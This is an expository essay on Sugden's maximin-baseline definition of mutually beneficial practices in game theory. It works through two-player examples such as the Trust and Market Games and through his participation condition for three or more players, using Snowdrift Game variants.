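# Maximin Baselines and the Definition of Mutual Benefit in Games with More Than Two Players

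## Games, payoffs and what a player can guarantee

An arrangement is mutually beneficial when everyone who takes part ends up better off than they would otherwise have been. Whether this is true depends on the alternative. A sale benefits both buyer and seller if the alternative was no sale, but the buyer may have lost by it if the shop next door was cheaper. A precise definition of mutual benefit therefore needs a baseline, the payoff from which to measure each person's gain or loss.

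One possible baseline is the maximin payoff, the highest payoff a person can guarantee herself whatever the others do. The economist Robert Sugden (2014) used it to define mutual benefit in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*. For two people, an outcome meets his definition if each gets more than she could have guaranteed alone. With three or more, everyone can exceed their maximin payoff even if one person does nothing and benefits from the others' work, so Sugden added a condition to exclude such free riders. Other writers use different baselines, such as the payoff the others could force on a person or the payoff she would have received without the agreement, and sometimes reach different conclusions about the same payoffs.

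These definitions use the vocabulary of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the field its first general form in 1944.

### Players, strategies and outcomes

A game has two or more players, each with a set of strategies to choose from. A strategy is a plan for what the player will do in every situation that can arise. If all players move once and simultaneously, a strategy is a single option, such as "cooperate". A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player, and so determines the outcome. A player's payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for her.

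Sugden's Dilemma Game has two players, Row and Column. Its payoffs could represent a situation in which each player can do the other a favour that lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2. A player cooperates by doing the favour and defects by withholding it, without knowing the other's choice in advance. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| The Dilemma Game | Column cooperates | Column defects |
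|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing her own strategy while the others keep to theirs. The only Nash equilibrium of the Dilemma Game is (defect, defect), where a player who switches drops from 0 to −1. From (cooperate, cooperate), Row can switch to defecting and get 2 instead of 1. From (cooperate, defect), she can switch and get 0 instead of −1, and Column can do the same from (defect, cooperate).

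A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from (defect, defect) to (cooperate, cooperate) is a Pareto improvement because both players go from 0 to 1, but moving to (defect, cooperate) is not, because Row gains 2 and Column loses 1. An outcome that allows no Pareto improvement is Pareto efficient, and in this game every outcome is efficient except the equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in their textbook *Multiagent Systems*, say the inefficiency of its equilibrium is what makes it troubling. Sugden does not call his game a Prisoner's Dilemma because he wants to leave open whether a rational player might cooperate.

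The Hi-Lo Game has a different difficulty. Here the players want the same thing and need only match each other.

| The Hi-Lo Game | Column plays high | Column plays low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (high, high) and (low, low) are Nash equilibria. If Column plays low, Row does best to play low too, even though both would prefer (high, high). Karpus and Radzvilas (2017) report in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games* that people choose high more than 90% of the time in experiments, but the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not rule out (low, low).

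### What a payoff measures

Sugden's payoffs measure how well each outcome serves a player's own interests, as she judges them. Many economists instead follow Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 redefined utility as whatever a person's behaviour shows she consistently pursues. A payoff in Samuelson's sense already reflects all her motives, including generosity and spite, so she cannot knowingly act against it.

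Whether payoffs include all of a player's motives matters for defining benefit. Karpus and Radzvilas, who think they should, describe a dilemma with cash prizes. Each player gets £2 if both cooperate and £1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets £3 and the other gets nothing. Row is a pure altruist who cares only about how much money Column gets. Column wants money but regards any unequal split as no better than getting nothing. Once the payoffs include these attitudes, (cooperate, cooperate) is the only Nash equilibrium and the dilemma disappears. Such payoffs are sensible for predicting what the two will do but odd as a measure of benefit, since Row now "gains" by giving up all her money. On Sugden's reading, Row can see that defecting would serve her interests better, cooperate anyway, and still lose something by it.

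Neither reading lets anyone compare one player's payoffs with another's. A player's payoffs record how she ranks the outcomes and, where chance is involved, how strongly she prefers one to another, but different players' payoffs have no common unit. Shoham and Leyton-Brown suggest imagining that each player is paid in a different currency, with unknown exchange rates. Ten units of currency A and three of B are better than nine of A and three of B whatever the rates, but nobody can tell whether they are better than nine of A and four of B.

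The Dilemma Game shows the problem with adding different players' payoffs together. The total is 2 at (cooperate, cooperate) and 1 at (defect, cooperate), so a rule of maximising the total favours cooperation. Multiplying all of Row's payoffs by 3 gives numbers that represent her preferences just as well. But the total is then 4 at (cooperate, cooperate) and 5 at (defect, cooperate), so the same rule favours Row defecting while Column cooperates. Karpus and Radzvilas make this point against any theory that takes the sum or average of payoffs as a group's goal. Such a theory needs a separate argument that the players' scales are comparable. A baseline needs no such argument, because it compares a player's payoff with another payoff of her own. If all her payoffs are tripled, or 10 is added to each, any payoff that was above her baseline is still above it.

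### The maximin payoff, step by step

To find a player's maximin payoff, take her strategies one at a time. For each, look at everything the others might do and write down the worst payoff that she could end up with. Then take the highest of these worst payoffs. In symbols, with *sᵢ* for a strategy of player *i*, *s₋ᵢ* for a combination of strategies of all the others, and *uᵢ* for her payoff:

maximin payoff of *i* = max over *sᵢ* of [ min over *s₋ᵢ* of *uᵢ*(*sᵢ*, *s₋ᵢ*) ]

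In the Dilemma Game, if Row cooperates, the worst that can happen is that Column defects, which gives her −1. If she defects, the worst is again that Column defects, which gives her 0. Her maximin payoff is the larger of the two, 0, and because the game is symmetric, Column's is 0 too. Row can guarantee herself at least this much whether or not Column wants to hurt her, which is why textbooks also call it her "security level".

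In Hi-Lo, Row's worst payoff from playing high is 0 (if Column plays low), and her worst payoff from playing low is also 0 (if Column plays high), so her maximin payoff is 0.

That last answer assumes that Row must pick one option outright, which game theorists call a pure strategy. She could instead use a mixed, or randomised, strategy and let chance decide, for instance by rolling a die and playing high only on a 1 or a 2. The payoff of a mixed strategy is an expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If Row plays high with probability *p*, her expected payoff is 2*p* when Column plays high and 1 − *p* when Column plays low.

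| Row's probability of playing high | Expected payoff if Column plays high | Expected payoff if Column plays low | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Row's worst-case expected payoff is highest when the two expected payoffs are equal, so 2*p* = 1 − *p*. This gives *p* = 1/3 and guarantees her an expected payoff of 2/3. Column cannot push this lower by randomising, because his mixture only averages the two middle columns, and both equal 2/3 at *p* = 1/3. Karpus and Radzvilas give the same figure for Hi-Lo, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown find it in Battle of the Sexes, where each player's own payoffs are also 2, 1, 0 and 0. In the Dilemma Game, randomising does not raise Row's maximin payoff above 0, because any chance of cooperating gives her an expected loss if Column defects.

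The 2/3 is a weaker sort of guarantee than the 0 because it holds only on average, and Row may still get 0 on any single occasion. It also requires that Column not see how the die fell. He may know that she plays high one time in three, but if he saw her actual choice he could mismatch it every time. Randomising also makes the distances between a player's payoffs matter, whereas with pure strategies only their order matters. For example, raising the payoff of (high, high) from 2 to 100 raises the maximin payoff from 2/3 to 100/101.

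Sugden leaves out randomising, so his baseline for Hi-Lo is 0. Allowing it would raise the baseline to 2/3, which makes no difference for most outcomes. For example, (low, low) gives each player 1, which is more than either baseline. The choice does matter for the game's third Nash equilibrium, in which each player plays high a third of the time and expects 2/3. Karpus and Radzvilas say that all three equilibria are mutually beneficial by Sugden's definition. That is right with a baseline of 0, but neither player gains from the third equilibrium if the baseline is the 2/3 that Karpus and Radzvilas calculate for players who may randomise. The baseline and the outcomes compared with it should either both allow randomising or both exclude it.

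The maximin payoff is sometimes confused with three other concepts that have similar names. The minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when she knows their plan and replies as well as she can. The philosopher John Rawls's "maximin" view of justice, his difference principle, compares people with one another, whereas a maximin payoff concerns one player and her own worst case. His principle requires inequalities to work "to the greatest advantage of the least advantaged", in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*. In the theory of fair division, a person's "maximin share" is the most she could be sure of getting if she split the goods into as many bundles as there are people and received the bundle she values least.

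### Better off than what?

Whether everyone gains from an outcome depends on the baseline. Suppose Row and Column end up at (low, low) in Hi-Lo, with 1 each. Both have gained compared with their maximin payoffs of 0, but if they previously played (high, high), both have lost 1.

A baseline can also be so low that nearly any outcome counts as mutually beneficial. Karpus and Radzvilas consider one such baseline, the worst payoff a player could get anywhere in the game. In the Dilemma Game that payoff is −1, so both players gain 1 at (defect, defect), even though each refuses the other any help and hardly anyone would call that cooperation. With the maximin payoff as the baseline, both gain 0.

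The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) retells a harder case from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Anchors usually sell for £100. A captain whose ship is in distress needs one at once, and the only seller at hand asks £5,000. If the captain would rather pay than risk his ship, both sides gain compared with no sale, but the captain loses £4,900 compared with the usual price. Locke took the market price as the standard and thought the sale unjust. Most philosophers who write on exploitation accept that a deal can leave both parties better off than before and still be unfair to one of them. Some of the disagreement over such deals is about whether to compare a party's outcome with what they had before or with what they were entitled to.

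The captain's maximin payoff is what he could be sure of if the seller did nothing for him, which here is whatever he would have left at sea without help. It does not depend on his past or his entitlements. Relative to this baseline, he gains by paying £5,000. Sugden accepts a baseline of this kind because, roughly, a person can secure it whatever others do, and so without their cooperation.

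## The two-player test: both sides above their guaranteed payoff

For two players, the definition makes one comparison for each of them. Let *a* be a strategy for the first player, *b* a strategy for the second, and *m₁* and *m₂* their maximin payoffs. The strategy profile (*a*, *b*) is a mutually beneficial practice if and only if

*u₁*(*a*, *b*) > *m₁* and *u₂*(*a*, *b*) > *m₂*

Both inequalities are strict, so the profile fails the test if either player gets only what she could have guaranteed herself. Sugden uses the word "practice" because he is mainly interested in patterns of behaviour that people already follow and expect of one another, such as paying for goods in a shop.

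The comparison also ensures that each player depends on the other. If a player gets more than her maximin payoff, the other could have left her with less by acting differently, so the other's choice contributed to her payoff. With more than two players, the comparison no longer ensures that everyone contributes. Sugden's example is the Snowdrift Game, in which three stranded drivers each choose to dig or wait.

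### The Trust, Market and Confidence Games

Sugden applies the definition to three games in which A moves first. If A holds, the game ends and both players get 0. If A sends, B chooses whether to return or keep. Payoffs are listed with A's first.

| Game | A holds | A sends, B returns | A sends, B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −1, 5 |
| Market Game | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
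| Confidence Game | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | −5, 0 |

In the Trust Game, A sends by investing one unit of money in an activity that yields a net surplus of four. If B returns, A gets his unit back and they split the surplus equally. If B keeps, she takes A's unit and the whole surplus.

The Market Game differs only in that keeping gives B −1 instead of 5. In Sugden's example, a baker hands a loaf over the counter, and the customer can pay or run out of the shop. Running would normally leave her worse off than paying, because she might be caught, the baker would probably refuse to serve her again, and people whose trust she needs later might hear of it.

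In the Confidence Game, B loses 2 by returning, which helps A but leaves B worse off than if A had never sent anything.

Sugden chose the numbers so that every maximin payoff is 0. A gets 0 by holding and risks a loss by sending. B cannot make A send, so she cannot guarantee herself more than 0. She can avoid a loss by planning to return in the Market Game, to keep in the Confidence Game, and to do either in the Trust Game. A profile therefore passes only if both players end up above 0. In the Trust and Market Games, only (send, return) passes. In the Confidence Game no profile passes, because B never gets more than 0.

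Whether B is tempted to keep does not affect these results. She would gain 3 by keeping instead of returning in the Trust Game and lose 3 by doing so in the Market Game, but (send, return) is a mutually beneficial practice in both.

### What the definition was for

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that we expect our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because they look to their own interest. Economists have mostly taken this to mean that each party to a trade intends only his own gain, and that the other's gain is a by-product. Critics of markets such as the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Michael Sandel accept this description and worry that such attitudes spread to the rest of life. Sugden, who had developed the idea with the economist Luigino Bruni, thinks traders need not have these attitudes. A baker and a customer can each intend that both gain, without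 being benevolent, and still behave just like the traders in an economics textbook. To describe this intention, he needed a definition of mutual benefit that covers ordinary purchases as well as acts of trust.

Trust was the harder of the two to explain. In experiments, some people in A's position send and some in B's position return, although a self-interested B would keep the 5. Economists usually explain unselfish behaviour by adding a motive to the player's preferences, but Sugden argues that the usual motives do not fit this behaviour.

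If B returns because she is altruistic or dislikes inequality, she would prefer (2, 2) to (−1, 5) even if A had done nothing to bring the choice about. Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, cite experimental evidence that people are more likely to make the generous choice after the other player has trusted them than when they are handed the same two options.

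B might instead return to avoid the guilt of disappointing A, who evidently expects her to return. But A's sending would signal the same expectation in the Confidence Game, where Sugden says a B who returned would be falling for a confidence trick. Compared with A holding, returning leaves B 2 better off in the Trust Game and 2 worse off in the Confidence Game. An account of trust therefore needs some notion of whether both sides gain.

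The economist Matthew Rabin proposed in 1993 that people repay kindness with kindness. In his theory, A is kind if, given what he expects B to do, he gives up some of his own payoff to raise hers. If A is certain that B will return, he is choosing between (0, 0) and (2, 2). He gives up nothing by sending, so sending is not kind, B has no kindness to repay, and she keeps. If she returns with probability *p*, A's expected payoff from sending is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1, so sending is a sacrifice only when *p* is below 1/3. The theory can explain why B might sometimes return to an A who expects to lose, but it cannot explain a settled practice in which A always sends and B always returns.

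Isoni and Sugden call this the Paradox of Trust. They illustrate it with an employer who pays more than the going wage because he expects harder work in return. A worker who is looking for kindness will notice that the employer expects to profit, and may conclude that she owes him nothing. If she instead sees the higher wage and the harder work as parts of an arrangement that benefits them both, his profit gives her no reason to withhold the extra effort. Isoni and Sugden accept that Rabin describes a real motive, which they call reciprocal kindness. They distinguish it from reciprocal cooperation, in which people play their part in a mutually beneficial practice provided that others do too.

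### Bacharach's team and its common goal

Sugden's account belongs to the theory of team reasoning. Someone who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?", looks for the combination of strategies that is best for the group, and then does her part in it. The economist Michael Bacharach worked out the fullest version. In his version, the team has a utility function that assigns a number to every strategy profile, and its members try to maximize that number. Bacharach assumed that the number rises when the members' payoffs rise, and otherwise left the function open. He suggested that it might add up the payoffs or include a principle of fairness.

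A function of this kind may favour a profile at which one member loses. Karpus and Gold (2016) show how in *Team Reasoning* by changing one payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A team that maximises the average payoff would have Row defect and Column cooperate, which gives Row 5 and Column 0. Column can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, so this profile fails Sugden's test, and only (cooperate, cooperate) passes.

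Adding up payoffs also gives an odd answer in the Trust Game, where the total is 4 whether B returns or keeps. A team that cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer that she return. Bacharach could avoid this by making fairness part of the team's goal, so that (2, 2) would rank highest. Sugden's objection would remain, because he thinks wanting each member to benefit is different from wanting the team to do well as a single entity. He also grants that Bacharach may not have been trying to describe cooperation for mutual benefit.

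The two accounts also differ on what a player should do when she doubts that the others will cooperate. In the Dilemma Game, Row raises the total by 1 if he cooperates, whatever Column does. If Row identifies with the team and the team's goal is to maximize the total, he should cooperate even if he is almost sure that Column will defect and leave him with −1. Sugden wants a theory in which people cooperate only if they have enough assurance that the others will too.

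Karpus and Gold trace this to a disagreement about how people come to reason as a team. In Bacharach's account, it depends on how a person happens to see the situation, much as one sees either a goblet or two faces in the well-known picture. In Sugden's, a person can choose to endorse team reasoning, and she may make her choice depend on what others do.

### The Market Game argument

Bacharach thought that people are more likely to see themselves as a team when a game has a property he called interdependence. Roughly, this means that some outcome is better for every player than some Nash equilibrium. Sugden reads this as treating self-interested play as the benchmark for mutual benefit, and uses the Market Game to argue against that benchmark.

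A self-interested customer pays, because she prefers 2 to −1. A self-interested baker who knows this hands over the bread. They reach (2, 2) without considering each other's benefit, and no other outcome is as good for either of them. Each is better off for having traded, and Sugden sees no reason why they could not understand the exchange as something they do together for the benefit of both. But if the gains from cooperation are only what people get beyond the results of self-interested play, the baker and the customer gain nothing from cooperating.

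Suppose a baker can hand a customer a loaf, and the customer can then pay or run off with it. If the customer pays, each gets 2. Running off is worth 3 to the customer in a shop without a camera and 1 in a shop with one. If the baseline is what self-interested players would get, it is (0, 0) without the camera, because the customer would run and so the baker would not sell, and (2, 2) with the camera. The same exchange of bread for money would then be mutually beneficial only in the shop without a camera. With the maximin payoff as the baseline, it is mutually beneficial in both shops.

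There are three reasons for caution, however. The first is that the Market Game has a second Nash equilibrium, (hold, keep), which gives both players 0. If B plans to keep, A does best to hold, and if A holds, B gets 0 whatever she plans. Since (2, 2) is better for both, the Market Game does have interdependence if any Nash equilibrium can serve as the baseline. Sugden's argument works only if the baseline is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, one in which each player's plan would still be best for her whenever she had to act on it. The plan to keep fails this requirement, because a B who received the bread would rather pay. The restriction is reasonable, since the baseline is supposed to be what self-interested people would really do.

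Self-interested play is still a sensible baseline for measuring what honesty or team spirit adds to a trade. By that measure, honesty adds nothing in the shop with the camera. Bacharach was asking when people start to think as a team, and they may well do so more readily when selfish play would go badly. The Market Game does not refute that hypothesis, but it counts against using the same baseline to decide whether both parties benefit.

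The maximin payoff can also change when the trade looks the same. Suppose an insurer compensates the baker for stolen bread so generously that he gets 2 whether the customer pays or runs. He can now guarantee himself 2 by handing over the loaf, so the sale, which gives him exactly 2, fails the test. This seems wrong, because he still needs a customer. The Market Game leaves out that need because it starts after the customer has asked for the loaf. If the game also includes her decision to come into the shop, the baker can no longer be sure of a sale, his maximin payoff returns to 0, and the trade passes. The maximin baseline therefore removes the dependence on the customer's temptation, but anyone applying it must choose carefully where the game begins.

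### From the 2011 sketch to the maximin payoff

Sugden had sketched an earlier version in 2011, in which a person motivated by mutual advantage would take part in a joint action if three conditions held: everyone gained compared with a "non-cooperative default", the gains were distributed reasonably fairly, and the person had reason to expect that everyone else would play their part. He left open how to define the default and what counted as reasonably fair.

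His examples used two different defaults. In the Trust Game he used the result of self-interested play, which is (0, 0). For buying bread he used not trading, which he thought the obvious choice. These defaults are the same in the Trust Game, where self-interested players do not trade, but differ in the bread shop, where they do. The 2014 definition resolves this inconsistency by dropping self-interested play as a baseline and using the maximin payoff in every game.

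The definition no longer includes the fairness condition. Sugden says that one could add minimum standards of fairness to define a fair mutually beneficial practice, but he does not do so. His account concerns practices that people already follow, and he thinks it would be inappropriate to require these to be perfectly fair by a standard that everyone endorses. The condition about expecting others to play their part is now in an account of how people reason instead of in the definition, so whether a practice benefits both players no longer depends on what either of them believes.

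### Practices that pass although better or fairer ones exist

The test does not rank the profiles that pass it. In the Hi-Lo Game, both (high, high) and (low, low) pass. Sugden intends this. He points to the informal conventions about who gives way to whom on the road. Drivers benefit greatly from these conventions, but nobody could work them out by reasoning about the best possible traffic system, and there is no guarantee that the existing ones are the best. If only the best practice counted as mutually beneficial, few real practices would.

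Any division of the gains also passes the test, as long as each player gets something. If returning in the Trust Game gave A 0.01 and B 3.99, it would still be mutually beneficial. So is the sale of an anchor for £5,000 in Locke's example, though the 2011 fairness condition would probably have excluded it.

In Karpus and Radzvilas's High Maximin game, the test selects a profile that many people would find a strange choice.

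| High Maximin | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays down** | 9, 0 | 9, 10 |

Row gets 9 by playing down, whatever Column does, so his maximin payoff is 9. Column's is 0. The profile (down, right) gives Column her best payoff, 10, and Row nearly his best, but it fails the test because Row gets no more than his guarantee. The only profile that passes is (up, left), where Row gets 1 more than his guarantee and Column gets only 1. Karpus and Radzvilas, whose own measure favours (down, right), say that an outcome at which a player gets only his maximin payoff may sometimes be a good solution for the team.

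Whether this is a fault depends on what the test is for. Row would get 9 anyway, so it is fair to say that only Column benefits at (down, right). But that doesn't mean the players should prefer (up, left). The test identifies outcomes from which both gain, and a group may have good reasons to choose an outcome from which only one player gains and nobody loses.

### Cooperating on condition that others do

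Sugden uses the definition as a premise in what he calls the Schema of Cooperative Team Reasoning. A player who endorses the schema accepts three premises about a practice:

1. Everyone in the group has reason to believe that the practice is mutually beneficial, reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it, and so on.
2. Each player has reason to believe that the others will play their parts, that the others have reason to believe the same of everyone but themselves, and so on.
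3. Each player has reason, in the same way, to believe that the others endorse this schema and act on it.

She concludes that she should play her own part, or do something else that is sure to leave every player at least as well off. The premise about playing parts leaves out what a player has reason to believe about herself, because she is still deciding what to do.

The schema may look circular because one of its premises is that others endorse it, but Sugden compares it to a contract that comes into force only when both parties have signed. The first to sign makes a real commitment, but it requires nothing of her until the other signs. He also considers a simpler schema without this premise, under which B would return in the Trust Game merely because she expects A to send and the practice benefits both. Sugden regards this as an intelligible moral principle, but it could not describe B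 as repaying A's trust, because she would not need to ask what A intended. He does not claim that either schema is the correct way to reason, only that a person might endorse the fuller one.

The assurance can come from experience. If A and B have often played the Trust Game and have always sent and returned, each has some reason to expect the same again. If A has good reason to think that B will keep, the schema's premises fail and it gives him no reason to send. This protects him from the loss that Bacharach's team member may have to accept.

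Relying on assurance also has a drawback, which appears in Hi-Lo. If two players come from a population where everyone plays low, following the schema means both play low. If they have no experience or other reason to expect high or low from each other, the schema doesn't determine a choice, because both practices are mutually beneficial and neither satisfies the premise about playing parts. Bacharach's players would choose high in either case, as long as each knew the other was reasoning as a member of the team.

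## Three or more players: the participation condition

Sugden uses the Snowdrift Game to show how the two-player test fails in larger groups. Three drivers, A, B and C, are stuck in the same snowdrift, and each has a shovel. Once one car has a way out, the other two can use it. Each driver chooses to dig or to wait, hoping that someone else will dig or that a snowplough will come. Digging lowers the diggers' payoffs by a total of 6, split equally among them, and every driver gains 4 if anyone digs.

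| Who digs | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The drivers are in identical positions, so swapping their names gives the other outcomes. For instance, if only C digs, C gets −2 and the other two get 4 each.

A driver who digs may end up digging alone and get −2. If she waits, she gets at least 0, so her maximin payoff is 0. Randomising does not raise it, because if no one else digs, any chance of digging gives her an expected loss.

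Whatever the others do, a self-interested driver does better to wait. She gets 0 instead of −2 if neither of them digs, 4 instead of 1 if one does, and 4 instead of 2 if both do. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for everyone to wait, although all three would rather that everyone dug. (Biologists use the same name for a two-player game in which clearing the road alone is worth the effort, so that a driver does best to dig if the other waits. Here the cost of 6 is more than the benefit of 4, and no driver would dig alone.)

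Sugden keeps the two-player requirement that each player get strictly more than her maximin payoff. He applies it to any number of players as his Condition 1, here called the gain condition. In the three-player Snowdrift Game, four profiles meet this condition, one in which all three players dig and three in which two dig and one waits.

Sugden thinks it is obvious that (dig, dig, dig) is mutually beneficial, since each driver works and gets 2. At (dig, dig, wait) the payoffs are 1, 1 and 4, so all three are again above 0. But C is a free rider, because A and B get at least 1 each if they both dig, whatever she does.

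With three players, someone who gets more than her guarantee may do so because of only one of the other two. A gets more than 0 because B digs, and B gets more than 0 because A digs, so the gain condition holds for both without any help from C.

### Checking every subgroup

Sugden's Condition 2, the participation condition, applies to subgroups as well as to single players. Take any subgroup *G*, from one player up to all but one, and call everyone outside it the complement, *G′*. Suppose that the members of *G* keep to their parts of a profile *s*, while the complement may do anything. For each member *j*, find the lowest payoff that she could then receive:

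*vⱼ*(*G*) = min over *t* of *uⱼ*(*G* plays its part of *s*, *G′* plays *t*)

Here *t* runs through every combination of strategies open to the complement. The subgroup benefits from the complement's participation if and only if

*uⱼ*(*s*) ≥ *vⱼ*(*G*) for every *j* in *G*, and *uⱼ*(*s*) > *vⱼ*(*G*) for at least one *j* in *G*

The participation condition holds if every such subgroup benefits from the participation of its complement. A profile that meets both conditions is a mutually beneficial practice.

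Three players form six subgroups smaller than the whole. For each, the table gives its members' payoffs at the two profiles, followed by the lowest payoffs the other players could leave them with.

| Subgroup | (dig, dig, dig): payoffs | Lowest possible | (dig, dig, wait): payoffs | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| A, B | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
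| A, C | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 | −2, 4 |
| B, C | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 | −2, 4 |

At (dig, dig, dig) every subgroup has something to lose, so the profile is a mutually beneficial practice. At (dig, dig, wait) the only subgroup with nothing to lose is A and B together, but that is enough to disqualify the profile. A and B get 1 each if C waits and 2 each if she digs, so her waiting is already the worst she can do to them.

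The condition requires little of a subgroup, as the row for A and C shows. If B stopped digging, A would drop from 1 to −2, but C would still get 4 because A would still be digging. The pair counts as benefiting from B's participation even though only A does.

The first of the two inequalities always holds, because the complement could play its part of *s*, which would give *j* exactly *uⱼ*(*s*). Her lowest possible payoff, *vⱼ*(*G*), therefore cannot exceed *uⱼ*(*s*). Only the strict inequality can fail, so the participation condition requires that, in each subgroup smaller than the whole, at least one member would be worse off under some other behaviour of the complement if the subgroup went on playing its part.

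The subgroup's own behaviour stays fixed, so the condition does not depend on what its members could secure by changing their own play. The comparison is with the worst that the complement could do, which may be worse for the subgroup than the complement staying out of the arrangement.

### Why two players need only one condition

In a two-player game, the only subgroups are the individual players. Suppose that a profile (*a*, *b*) meets the gain condition, so that *u₁*(*a*, *b*) > *m₁*, where *m₁* is the first player's maximin payoff. Since *m₁* is the highest of her worst-case payoffs over all her strategies, it is at least as high as her worst case from playing *a*. Her payoff at (*a*, *b*) is therefore higher than that worst case, which means the second player could have left her with less. She benefits from the second player's participation, and by the same reasoning the second player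 benefits from hers. The gain condition thus implies the participation condition, and Sugden's general definition gives the same results as the earlier one for every two-player game.

The argument for a single player works however many other players there are. In a profile that meets the gain condition, every one-player subgroup therefore passes, and only subgroups of two or more need checking. With three players, these are the three pairs, and the complement of each pair is one person. A three-player profile that meets the gain condition is therefore a mutually beneficial practice exactly when each player, by acting differently, could make at least one of the other two worse off. At (dig, dig, wait), A and B could each do this but C could not, so the profile is not a mutually beneficial practice.

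Sugden points out that with more than two players neither condition implies the other. The profile (dig, dig, wait) meets the gain condition but fails the participation condition. The reverse happens if the cost of digging rises from 6 to 15 and all three dig. Each then bears a cost of 5 for a benefit of 4 and ends up with −1. Waiting would have guaranteed 0, so the gain condition fails. The participation condition holds because each digger is better off when the others dig too. If one driver stopped, the other two would drop from −1 to −3.5 each, and a driver left to dig alone would drop to −11.

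If digging costs *c* and all the drivers dig, each gets a payoff of 4 − *c*/3. This is above her maximin payoff when *c* is between 0 and 12, so (dig, dig, dig) meets both conditions. When *c* is 12 or more, it meets only the participation condition.

### Why single players are not enough

Requiring each player to contribute something to someone works for three players, as the result about pairs shows, but not for four. Suppose that a fourth driver, D, is also stuck in the drift. A and B dig, which leaves them with 1 each. C and D free-ride on the digging, staying in their cars and passing each other coffee and sandwiches. Each gains 1 from the other and so gets 5 in total. All four are above their maximin payoff of 0, and each does something for somebody. But A and B together get nothing from C and D, so the profile fails Sugden's condition.

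Karpus and Radzvilas paraphrase Sugden's definition as requiring, besides the maximin threshold, that each player's participation be necessary for the payoffs in question. This paraphrase is harmless in the two-player games where they use it, but not in the four-driver case. There, the payoffs of 1, 1, 5 and 5 depend on all four drivers playing their parts, so the paraphrase would admit a profile that Sugden's condition excludes.

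Requiring every player to benefit from every other player would be too strict. Sugden describes a variant of the Snowdrift Game in which A's digging benefits only A and B, B's benefits only B and C, and C's benefits only C and A. Suppose each digger loses 3 and produces a benefit of 2 for herself and 2 for the next driver round the circle. A driver who digs alone gets −1, waiting guarantees 0, and if all three dig, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. A gets nothing from B, B gets nothing from C, and C gets nothing from A, but every subgroup gets something from its complement. A and B together, for example, benefit from C, who helps A. The profile passes both conditions, and it would be odd if it did not, since each driver gives help as well as receiving it.

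### Drawing the benefits as arrows

The circle is a case in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action:

*uᵢ*(*s*) = *c₁ᵢ*(*s₁*) + *c₂ᵢ*(*s₂*) + … + *cₙᵢ*(*sₙ*)

The term *cⱼᵢ*(*sⱼ*) is what player *j*'s action adds to player *i*'s payoff, and it may be negative. The term *cᵢᵢ*(*sᵢ*) is the effect of player *i*'s action on her own payoff. The Dilemma Game has this form, since doing the favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2, whatever the receiver does. The original Snowdrift Game does not, because the value of one driver's digging depends on who else digs.

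In games where players' contributions are separate, the participation condition can be pictured as a graph with a dot for each player. An arrow runs from *j* to *i* if *j*, by playing her part, gives *i* more than the least she could, that is, if *cⱼᵢ*(*sⱼ*) is above its minimum. Because the contributions are separate, the worst that players outside a subgroup can do to a member is each contribute the least they can. A subgroup therefore has something to lose exactly when at least one arrow runs into it from outside, and the participation condition holds when this is true of every subgroup smaller than the whole.

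The condition requires an arrow to enter every subgroup short of all the players. This holds exactly when one can get from any player to any other by following arrows. If one can, any route from a player outside a subgroup to a player inside it must include an arrow that enters the subgroup, as the condition requires. If one cannot get from some player *x* to some player *y*, then no arrow leads out of the group made up of *x* and everyone reachable from *x*, because the player it led to would also be reachable from *x*. The remaining players, including *y*, therefore form a subgroup that no arrow enters, and the condition fails.

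Two pairs of traders illustrate the failure. A and B exchange goods, C and D exchange goods, and each trader gains 2, but the pairs do not interact. Arrows run both ways within each pair and none run between the pairs, so A and B together get nothing from C and D. The four-player profile is therefore not a mutually beneficial practice, even though all four players gain and nobody free rides.

If B also trades with C, that one trade makes all four traders part of one practice. Arrows now run both ways along a chain from A to B to C to D, so there is a path from any trader to any other. A never meets D, but the pair of A and B would lose if C stopped trading with B. By this reasoning, a whole economy can be one mutually beneficial practice even if nearly all its members are strangers, provided that trade links them all.

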